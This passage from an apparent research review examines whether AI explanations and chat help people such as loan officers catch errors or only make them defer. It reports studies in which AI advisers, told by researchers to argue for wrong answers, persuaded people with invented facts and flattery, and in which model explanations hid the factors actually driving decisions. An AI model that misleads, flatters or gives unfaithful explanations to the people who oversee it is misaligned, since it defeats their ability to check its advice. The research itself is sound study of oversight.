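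The way the officer phrases a follow-up matters for the same reason. "Wasn't it really her address?" suggests a reason, and the model can simply agree. In Okumura's tests, the follow-up that restored the missing caveat pointed towards the better answer, so the result does not show that the models would have rejected a misleading one.

Systems that calculate their explanations separately from the dialogue have an advantage. If the user objects, the language model may describe a SHAP value of −0.25 differently, but the value itself cannot change.

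### Testing a reason by its predictions

An imperfect explanation can still be useful if it helps the overseer predict what the system will do. This is the best reply to the findings about hints, and Mayne and colleagues devised a way to measure it. A model judges a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will judge a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction.

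The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the second model predicts 70% of answers correctly without explanations and 76% with them, the score is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means they made the predictions less accurate.

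Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics, the scores ran from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed roughly a third of the prediction errors. To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much, the researchers also tried explanations by other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger, which suggests that a model's explanation of its own answer contains some information about how it decides.

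The predictors in that study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations improved people's predictions too, by an amount that depended on how the researchers had altered the cases. The explanations also made people more confident, which is a risk whenever an explanation is misleading.

Some explanations misled every predictor, in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the larger commercial ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved, which showed that the principle did not govern its choice. Asking the model to defend the principle might instead have produced a persuasive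 defence.

A loan officer can copy this method. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan and explains that the applicant's poor credit history outweighs a good income. Before testing this explanation, she writes down that a good credit history should change the recommendation and a different address should not. She then submits each altered file in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and leaves out her own opinion. She also submits the original file several times to see how much the answer varies on its own. If changing the address reverses the recommendation and repeating the original file does not, the explanation omitted a factor that affected the recommendation.

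An overseer should test the ordinary features as well as the sensitive ones. In Mayne and colleagues' study of income predictions, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead if the altered case differed in education. Differences in sex, race or age had no such effect. The models seemed to have the most trouble describing how they used the facts most relevant to the task.

Her choice of altered files limits what she can learn. Realistic cases, such as pairs of past applicants who differ in one or two respects, are a good start, because even a model built to detect artificial copies would treat them as real people. But they can't separate the effects of features that always occur together. In the bank where every applicant from one district rents and nobody else does, no pair of past applicants would show whether the model refuses people for renting or for living in that district.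 To find out, she has to invent a renter from somewhere else, keep the rest of the file plausible, and accept some risk that the model treats an invented applicant differently from a real one.

She also needs a decision aid that will run an altered file, as the loan assistant by He and colleagues does.

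## When does an explanation help a person catch an error?

Testing a recommendation with altered files takes effort, and most experiments on explanations give people no way to do it. Participants see a recommendation and one explanation, then decide without being able to ask questions. These experiments are the baseline for judging whether conversation adds anything. In the early ones, explanations tended to make people accept advice more often whether it was right or wrong, and so did not produce appropriate reliance.

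### Acceptance rises whether the advice is right or wrong

By 2020 researchers had published several studies in which people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in every study they tabulated, the AI alone would have done even better. In one, participants recognised fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 87.0%.

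When an AI is much more accurate than the person it advises, anything that makes the person accept more of its advice will raise their accuracy. Suppose a loan officer and a decision aid disagree about whether to approve 40 loans, and the aid is right about 30 of them. Fluent explanations persuade her to switch on eight of the 40, regardless of who is right. On average, she corrects six mistakes and makes two new ones, a gain of four. If the aid is right about only 20 of the 40, the same eight switches correct four mistakes and add four, on average. In both cases, she is no better at telling good advice from bad.

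Bansal and colleagues picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 online participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a written argument for an LSAT answer. In every condition, people and AI together did better than either alone. But adding explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than showing the answer and confidence alone. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

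One beer review in the study opened with praise and ended with criticism. If only the praise was highlighted, a reader could easily stop there. In a pilot, highlighting the words for both verdicts weakened this effect. The researchers then tried explaining both verdicts only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

It is unusual for people working with an AI to do better than either would alone, as these participants did. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and compared each combination with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combinations did worse, with a Hedges' g (the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation) of −0.23 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. They did better than the human alone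 in cases where the human outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was the stronger of the two.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using software agents to search for papers and extract data. They drew on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of the better partner in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone. Experiments in which the AI explained itself showed larger gains over people alone (p = .002), but the researchers reported no such link for gains over the better partner. That is the pattern to expect if explanations mainly make people accept more advice from an AI that outperforms them. But the analysis was exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other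 ways. The researchers also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

### What a check costs

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that the disappointing results came from explanations that were too much work to check. On their account, a person who receives advice can accept it, do the task herself, or check the explanation, and she chooses by weighing effort against benefit. A simplified version says that she has reason to check when

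chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error to her > cost of the check

Suppose an aid errs in one case out of 20, reading its explanation reveals half of the errors, and each undetected error gives the loan officer an extra hour of work. Reading the explanation then saves her an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5 minutes per case, so she has reason to read it if that takes one minute but not if it takes ten. A wrongly refused applicant may lose much more than an hour, but the officer will count that loss only if she cares about it or has to answer for it.

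The researchers tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with the help of an AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (Stanford HAI, 2023) describes the explanations. Turn-by-turn directions in words did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, because following them took as much work as solving the maze. Other explanations drew the route on the maze in red. People accepted fewer wrong exits when the drawing showed the route running into a wall, and fewer still when the line changed colour at the wall. The effect was strongest in the hardest mazes and absent in easy ones, which people could solve without help.

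Overreliance also fell when a correct solution earned a bonus. In another study, participants could give up some of their pay for the AI's help, and they valued that help more when the maze was hard and when the explanation was simple.

So an explanation can reduce overreliance without any extra step that forces people to think. But few explanations expose an error as clearly as the effective drawings did, where a line through a wall proved that the route was wrong. A chart of feature contributions gives a person no comparable proof that a loan decision is wrong. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few ways to produce explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do.

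### Whether there is anything to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify that the AI's answer is correct, and that spelling out the AI's reasoning does not by itself make this possible. In their view, most tasks do not allow easy verification with any kind of explanation.

The loan officer's SHAP chart names the credit history as the main reason for refusal, so she can look up the record and may find that it belongs to someone else. But if the record is correct, she can't tell from the chart whether this applicant would repay, even with a larger bonus or a free afternoon. The two accounts therefore imply different measures for a bank that wants its officers to catch more errors. On the first, the bank should make checking quicker or give officers more reason to avoid errors. On the second, it must give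 them information that settles whether an applicant would repay, and for many loans no such information is available on the day.

Fok and Weld also distinguished grading reliance by outcome (whether the advice was right in the case at hand) from grading it by strategy (whether following the advice was a sensible policy given what the person could know). Suppose an aid is right about 95% of routine applications and the officer about 80%. If she follows the aid when it is wrong, that counts as overreliance under outcome grading, although following it was the better bet. The experiments described here used outcome grading, so some of the overreliance they record may be reasonable.

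Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested how explanations work as decisions get harder. Two hundred online participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, with an AI's prediction on display. Half of them, roughly, also saw which words had counted for and against the prediction. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

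difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, and 0.2 is the lowest that share can be with five options. If 84% agree on an answer, the difficulty is 0.2, and if 52% agree, it is 0.6.

On easy biographies, people with explanations accepted wrong predictions less often than people without them. Acceptance rose with difficulty in both groups, but it rose faster with explanations, and on the hardest biographies people with explanations accepted wrong predictions slightly more often. The effect of explanations on acceptance varied significantly with difficulty (p = .039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = .118), and the result is based on only 14 biographies. Even on easy biographies, seeing a wrong prediction made people more likely to choose that answer than if they had seen no prediction.

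This looks like the opposite of the maze result, in which explanations helped most when the task was hardest. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that tasks can be hard in two ways. A hard maze takes longer but has one solution that anyone can confirm, whereas a hard biography takes no longer to read but fits several professions. In the loan office, a long file with a mistake in the income calculation is like the maze, and an explanation that points to the faulty line could help a great deal. A borderline applicant is like the ambiguous biography. The officer has no firm answer of her own to compare with the advice, yet these are the cases where she is likely to want help most.

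### Explanations of puzzles and of arguments

Fluent text from a language model might be easier to check than highlights or charts, or it might only be more persuasive. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects in three experiments with university students, who were paid for each correct answer.

The first study used visual puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing one from eight options. Twenty-seven students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either text from a language model or a heatmap of the picture. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, but the explanation did not raise it further (48.8%). The explanation did raise their average confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, compared with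 3.66 when they answered alone. When the AI was wrong, 33.67% of answers were correct both before and after the explanation.

The other two experiments gave each student one form of support. A hundred students solved visual puzzles and 80 answered LSAT questions, in groups of 20. Every student with the AI's help saw six right answers and four wrong ones. The researchers counted a recovery when a student rejected a wrong answer and also found the right one. The table gives the main results.

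| Task | Shown beside the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT questions | Explanation by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
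| LSAT questions | Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In the puzzles, students recovered from 16.2% of wrong answers with an explanation and 37.5% with probabilities. With 20 students and four wrong answers each, that amounts to 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. In the first version of the paper, the researchers claimed that explanations substantially suppressed recovery and that probabilities did significantly better. The current version is more cautious because the difference was not statistically significant (p = .055). The researchers had not calculated in advance how many students they would need.

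The groups also differed in more than the form of support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answers with explanations, while DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles, produced the answers with probabilities. The researchers picked each group's ten puzzles separately. One model's mistakes may have been easier to spot. A list of probabilities also shows the second most likely answer, which could have led some students to the right one.

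On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations did best on every measure. Students accepted more right answers and recovered from more wrong ones. However, the significance test for recovery is unreliable because the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy. Two different measures would be very unlikely to produce identical statistics, so at least one is probably a reporting error. Students also still failed to recover from more than half of the wrong answers.

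The verifiability account offers one reason why the tasks differed. A reader can check a written argument against the wording of an LSAT question, but has to match a written account of shapes to a picture. Cohen and colleagues suggested something similar, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The LSAT explanations came from a newer model, ChatGPT-5, which the researchers had asked for a sentence or two on each of the four options. An explanation that covers the alternatives gives a doubtful reader more to consider than an argument for one answer. The LSAT probabilities were also poor guides, because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high ones when it was wrong.

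An alternative to explanation is to let the AI decide only when it is sure. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if the AI had decided whenever its top two options were more than ten percentage points apart and the student had decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, higher than in any group. But the calculation reuses the answers of the same 20 students who saw probabilities, and the rule would let the AI's confident errors stand.

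### Evidence from outside the model

Probabilities and explanations both come from the system the overseer is checking, but sources give her something else to compare its advice with. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with supporting details (what the researchers called an explanation), some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

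| Theta's answer | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as in the study by Bansal and colleagues. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart. Without explanations or sources, wrong answers were more convincing than right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

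People opened a link to a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who did not. People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect other differences between those who clicked and those who didn't. The links also led to real and mostly relevant pages, which links in commercial products do not always do.

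An explanation can also contain evidence against itself. Theta wrongly answered yes to the question about Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. The verifiability account would still predict a gap, since the reader could do the division. This also means that making an explanation more consistent may make it more dangerous when the answer is wrong.

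When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people said they would ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time. When it included an explanation, the figure fell to 27.6%. People could not actually ask a question, so this measures only their inclination, but it suggests that a good opening explanation may discourage the questions that a dialogue system is meant to invite.

The inconvenience of following links may explain the small number of clicks better than indifference to evidence does. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) placed the evidence in the same window as the advice. Its 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and a figure for how certain the AI was. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or call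 for more research, and they could click to open two evidence documents. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read neither.

This time only three people opened no documents, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. The explanations made no reliable difference to how much people relied on the verdicts. People used wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. Those without an explanation were the most likely to open all the evidence, with 83% doing so, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

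Explanations therefore replaced some of the reading, but people in this study did not become noticeably more gullible. Warren and colleagues attributed this to the evidence, but their experiment cannot confirm it because every group had the evidence. The task also made it easy to be cautious, since anyone in doubt could call for more research instead of committing to an answer. A loan officer with a deadline may not have that option, and the documents that would settle her question may not exist yet.

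### Fifty cases in a row

The number of cases could affect how carefully people check. In many of these experiments, participants worked through a long series in one sitting, up to 50 decisions in the study by Bansal and colleagues. If boredom makes people careless, some of the overreliance may come from the design of the studies. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues gave 47 people 50 biographies to classify, in ten blocks that each contained one wrong prediction. Some people did all ten blocks in one session, while others received one block at a time on their phones, at least an hour apart. In both groups, some people saw explanations and some did not.

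Overreliance rose over the series by about 1.5 percentage points per block in most conditions, or about 13 points from the first block to the last. In the single session, the time people spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. Complacency could explain these changes, but people may also have come to trust the AI because it was right four times out of five.

The short sessions were meant to decide between these readings but did not. Overreliance was no lower overall among people who had breaks. Over the series, it fell slightly for those who had breaks and no explanations but rose for those who had breaks and explanations. Each group was so small that this contrast could be noise. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so several short sessions may have been as tiresome as one long one. Whatever caused the rise, a loan officer with 50 files in her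 queue is in much the same position as these participants. Experiments with eight questions, like those on sources and fact-checking, cannot show how carefully she would read the fiftieth explanation.

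## Does conversation make people scrutinise more or defer more?

At Delft University of Technology, He and colleagues used their loan assistant to test whether conversation helps people check a recommendation or only convinces them of it. The 306 online participants judged each of ten applicants twice, before and after seeing the recommendation. Seven of the ten recommendations were correct. In a pilot, people working without recommendations had scored about 60%.

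One of the five groups saw only the recommendation. Another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation under separate tabs. Two groups got the same explanations from the scripted chat with buttons, and in one of these groups the assistant steered the conversation towards the features behind the participant's own first decision. The last group used the GPT-4 version. The table gives the averages, and the minutes cover the whole study, including questionnaires.

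| What came with the recommendation | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Agreement with the aid | Accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.57 | 74% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 86% | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 0.60 | 0.23 | 89% | 67% | 52 |
| Steered chat | 0.52 | 0.26 | 85% | 64% | 45 |
| Language-model chat | 0.48 | 0.11 | 89% | 63% | 62 |

When the aid was wrong and people had initially been right, those without explanations kept their answer a little more than half the time, while those using the language-model chat kept it about one time in nine. More than half of that drop was already present with the dashboard, which involved no conversation. All four groups with explanations gave up significantly more right answers than the group without. People using the two scripted chats kept their right answers slightly less often than those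 using the dashboard, but only the language-model chat was significantly worse than the dashboard.

On average, people with explanations also corrected more of their own mistakes, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .059). Accepting all ten recommendations would have scored 70%, which is higher than any group's accuracy. The gain from corrected mistakes is uncertain. He and colleagues treat the scripted chat's relative AI reliance of 0.60 as a significant improvement on 0.35, but their test across the groups gave p = .026, which missed the .0125 threshold they had set because they were testing four hypotheses.

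Haste does not explain the lost answers, because people with the language-model chat spent almost three times as long on the study as people without explanations, although some of that time went on waiting for replies. They relied too much on the aid but were not obviously complacent. The figures for self-reliance rest on few decisions, because the aid was wrong only three times per participant. The stakes were also very low, at five pence for each correct decision.

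The steered chat was meant to make people more critical by showing them where their reasons differed from the aid's. He and colleagues expected it to improve both trust and appropriate reliance compared with the ordinary scripted chat, but it changed neither significantly. Seeing the differences may have led people to side with the aid. Someone who learns that the feature she relied on most ranks ninth in the aid's calculation might conclude that she was wrong to care about it.

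### Better understanding, or only more agreement?

He and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding of the aid between people who used the dashboard and people who used either of the two scripted chats, and they concluded that their hypothesis of better understanding through chat had no support. People with a dashboard or a scripted chat rated the aid as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but the chats did not score significantly higher than the dashboard on any measure of trust. In their abstract, He and colleagues still claim that the conversational interface can lead to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, which reflects small differences in the averages.

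The result for the language-model chat, 0.11, needs a different caution because it is the study's most striking figure but comes from its weakest design. He and colleagues added this group as a follow-up that was not in the plan they registered before collecting data. They also recruited its 61 members separately, instead of randomly assigning people to the language model or the dashboard.

People with the language-model chat also saw a different mix of explanations from people with the scripted chats. Over the ten cases, they opened the chart of a feature's general influence fewer than four times, compared with about 14 times for people with the scripted chats, and made more use of explanations of the single case, such as SHAP and counterfactuals. The scripted chat always listed its options in the same order, which may have led people to open the general chart more often. A difference between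 the groups could therefore come from the explanations people read as much as from the conversation.

People could ask the system anything, and the chat logs give some idea of what they asked. They sent 1,946 messages, about three per applicant, and around 40% of these used one of five suggested questions. Other messages were greetings, and some asked for an opinion, such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" An overseer who asks this is handing the decision back to the system by asking it for another recommendation.

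### Learning that an adviser is bad

Ten cases give people little time to learn how good an aid is, but an overseer who works with one for months might learn when to doubt it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) looked for such learning in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

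The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, this was always the right answer for some participants and always a wrong one for others. In the fifth, the adviser argued against each participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

Their third experiment, with 420 students, is the most relevant to overreliance. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). By random assignment, some students learned the correct answer after every question and others never did. Some had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. The table shows how many switched from their right answer to the wrong one.

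| Adviser's first four answers | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Students who received feedback learned to discount a bad adviser. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference, and the adviser that had been wrong every time misled slightly more people.

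The 67% matters as much as the 21%. These students had watched the adviser succeed four times, and two thirds of them then let it talk them out of an answer they had been almost sure of. Following an adviser with a perfect record may be a sensible strategy, but judged by its outcome it was overreliance here, and feedback did not prevent it. Decision aids that banks and hospitals choose to keep normally have good track records too.

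The first two experiments used a question on which students had little confidence, and the adviser was right about it half the time. With feedback, 61% switched to the answer of an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. The students who received feedback evidently knew something was wrong, since they rated this adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Without feedback, 89% switched to the bad adviser's answer, compared with 90% for an adviser that had always been right.

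Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in an adviser started high and that they lost it only when they saw errors. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and come to trust a helpful adviser. A loan officer may not see errors for a long time, because a default can take years to appear, and if she refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid.

These experiments differ from ordinary oversight. The researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to invent facts, whereas a decision aid usually errs by accident. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and were not accountable to anyone. The adviser was also not explaining another model's recommendation. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to apply to loan officers. The effect of feedback is more robust, because it appeared both when students were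 unsure of their answers and when they were confident, and the third experiment confirmed it with random assignment.

### When talking exposes a false claim

Conversation helped people resist falsehoods under some conditions. In one question, people had to work out when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day ten. The answer is day nine. When the model had to argue for day five, it admitted in 54% of conversations that this was wrong. A person who asks how big the starter would be on day six will soon expose a contradiction in that argument.

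In the third experiment, students without feedback disagreed with the adviser on some of the first four questions. In conversation, they then adopted its view 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. With only a hint, they did so 25% and 32% of the time, so they could not tell right advice from wrong. The conversation, or at least the arguments in it, seems to have given them claims they could test. However, there was no such gap on the first question (65% against 59%), and the right and wrong advisers talked to different students.

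A cleaner analysis pools the four experiments and uses only questions where the adviser's record could not interfere. True claims had a larger persuasive advantage over false ones when people were more confident beforehand. For people who were 50% confident in their answer, a true claim was about one percentage point more persuasive than a false one. At 90% confidence the gap was about 17 points, mostly because people who were right kept their answers. However, participants gave only 21% of their original answers with such high confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. A conversation protects an overseer most when she already knows the answer, which is when she is least likely to ask.

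The students without feedback who had rejected many of the bad adviser's arguments were just as easy to mislead on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This would mean that a loan officer who overrules the aid one day has little protection against being misled the next, unless someone confirms that she was right.

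Models arguing for a wrong answer conceded in 8% of conversations, while models arguing for a right one conceded in just 1 of 1,467. An admission of error was therefore strong evidence of error, unlike a concession from an assistant that gives way to most objections. But these models were instructed to hold their position. GPT-5, used in the last experiment with a set of questions that left out the sourdough one, did not concede in any of its 702 conversations. If a supplier instructs a model to defend its recommendations, a concession will be strong evidence of error, but overseers will rarely see one.

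### Chat compared with other kinds of help

Conversation can make information easier to find, as it did for the health workers who used TalkToModel, but that doesn't mean it makes a model's errors easier to find. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 people to predict hourly bike rentals with the help of a model deliberately trained on too little data. The model made odd predictions, such as more rentals in strong wind. Everyone saw charts of how each feature affected the prediction. One group could ask a chatbot about the charts, and the other had a fixed list of questions and answers.

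Participants practised on 16 cases, finding out after each one how far off they and the model had been, and then made new predictions without help. On the new cases the model was off by about 121 rentals on average and the participants by about 99, so they had learned to correct it. The chatbot made no difference. Its users were off by 101 rentals on average and the other group by 98. When the researchers asked in which range of a feature the model went wrong, chatbot users answered correctly 34% of the time and the others 31%, compared with 17% for guessing.

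Kruschel and colleagues call these results preliminary but would not expect a larger sample to change them much. Their figures leave more room for doubt, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in error, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from about 10 rentals in the chatbot's favour to about 15 against it, and the whole improvement on the model was only 21 rentals. Participants also made modest use of the help they had. The researchers had told both groups that the model was faulty and, unlike the students in the no-feedback conversations, both groups received feedback on every practice case.

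*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) tested 134 managers and other decision-makers from manufacturing and related industries. Participants completed three tasks of increasing complexity using machine signals, alarms and maintenance records from a simulated factory. Some viewed the data on a dashboard, and others asked a chatbot about it. Chatbot users reported a lower workload overall and finished the simpler tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither group was consistently more accurate.

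Everyone did the tasks in the same order, from simple to complex, so practice with the dashboard might account for some of the chatbot's shrinking advantage. The chatbot retrieved data rather than recommending decisions that a manager could accept or reject. When Figliè and colleagues asked people how willing they would be to rely on the system in future, they did not prefer the chatbot as the sole basis for later decisions. That suggests some caution, but it does not measure whether anyone followed wrong advice.

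Neither study measured how often people gave up a right answer, so neither contradicts the Delft result. In all three experiments, people who could converse with the system were about as accurate as people with a static display, which suggests that conversation by itself does not make people better at the task.

### The illusion of understanding

He and colleagues attribute the overreliance in their study to an illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how something works. A person who has asked several questions and received sensible answers may feel that she understands how the aid works. Testing this would require measuring whether conversation widens the gap between how well people think they understand the aid and how well they can predict its behaviour. He and colleagues did not do this, so the illusion is their interpretation of the result.

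Some of the study's data fit the idea that a false sense of understanding leads people to defer. The more strongly people felt that the explanations had taught them which features mattered, the fewer of their own right answers they kept (a correlation of −0.29). But people who scored higher on the study's objective measure of understanding also kept fewer (−0.30). If a false sense of understanding were the whole problem, real understanding should have protected people from giving up right answers.

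The objective measure of understanding may partly explain why high scores went together with following the aid. It compares the three features that a participant named as important to her own decision with the features that SHAP ranked highest for the aid. Someone who understood the aid perfectly but rejected its reasoning would get a low score, so high scores may indicate agreement as much as understanding.

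On that reading, the language-model group's results are odd, because it had the lowest score of any group with explanations yet agreed with the aid in 89% of decisions. Its members seem to have accepted the aid's recommendations while citing features that those recommendations were not based on. A loan officer who did the same could give her credit committee only reasons that differed from those behind the recommendation she had followed.

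### Fluency

Well-written text may also persuade people whether or not they feel they understand the aid. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with written explanations instead of a chatbot, which made it easier to isolate the effect of the writing. Their 320 participants were shown a prediction from GPT-4o and judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a set income. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation by the model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers used only cases in which the model made the same prediction under all three style instructions, so that changing the style did not change the prediction.

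Explanations made people rely more on the predictions, whether right or wrong, but did not significantly change accuracy (p = .44). Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive styles may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Participants learned after every case whether they had been correct, but this feedback did not cancel the effect. They could not ask questions, so text alone can produce the kind of deference that He and colleagues saw, as single written explanations did in earlier experiments.

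It is harder to establish whether conversation adds anything to the text. In the Delft study, the natural comparison is between the scripted chat (0.23) and the language-model chat (0.11). He and colleagues report no significant difference between the two, and the groups also differed in how they were recruited and which explanations they saw. Jones and colleagues found that conversations misled 42% of students overall and hints only 17%, but the hints gave no reasons. Their experiment did not include a written argument that students could not reply to, so it cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the exchange.

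In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to GPT-5 and others to a human adviser, another participant given the same instructions. When the adviser disagreed on the first question, GPT-5 changed people's minds 83% of the time and human advisers 50%. Both kinds of conversation involved taking turns, so turn-taking cannot account for the difference. They also had about the same number of messages, but GPT-5's were roughly four times as long and used far more mathematics and general principles. GPT-5 was also more accurate. When arguing for a true answer, it made false statements in about 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for human advisers, so part of its advantage may have come from better arguments rather than smoother ones.

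### Flattery

An adviser that praises the overseer's question may make her less wary of its advice. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in all their conversations, after checking its labels against those of human readers. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. When the adviser's opening message contained flattery, the odds of persuading the person were about 2.5 times as high, after controlling for the length and hostility of the person's first message. If an adviser would otherwise persuade half of the people, odds 2.5 times as high would mean persuading about 71%.

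No one assigned flattery at random, though, and a model may flatter people who already sound receptive in ways that the labels miss. A comparison between models also suggests that flattery isn't essential to persuasion. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in only 8%, yet GPT-5 was highly persuasive. He and colleagues did not analyse their chatbot's replies for flattery, so it is only a possible contributor to their result.

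### Effort already spent

The last possible explanation is the effort of the conversation itself. Someone who has questioned the aid for ten minutes may feel that she has done her checking, whatever the answers were, and may not want to conclude that she wasted the time. The Delft averages fit this idea. From least time spent to most, the groups were no explanation, the dashboard, the steered chat, the scripted chat and the language-model chat, and relative self-reliance fell at every step. But the five groups differed in many other ways, and people who were already inclined to accept the aid's advice may have enjoyed exploring it and so spent longer.

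Jones and colleagues found little or no relation between the length of a conversation and how persuasive it was. In their second experiment, longer conversations were slightly less persuasive. But the conversations were short, averaging just over a minute in the first experiment, so participants had little effort to justify. Willingness to think mattered somewhat more than length. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were a little harder to persuade, while those who claimed expertise in the subject were not. To find out whether time spent questioning an aid makes people accept its advice, researchers would have to give everyone the same information and randomly vary the number of turns needed to get it.

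## What do doctors and other professionals do with such advice?

Most people in the experiments on conversation were students or online participants, who lost at most a few pence by being wrong. Doctors know the subject, so they may recognise a bad reason for the advice, and they have to answer for what happens to the patient, so they have more cause to look for one. Researchers have tested the effect of knowledge far more than the effect of responsibility, since nearly all the experiments with professionals use short written cases (vignettes) or stored images, where a wrong diagnosis harms nobody.

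### Planted errors

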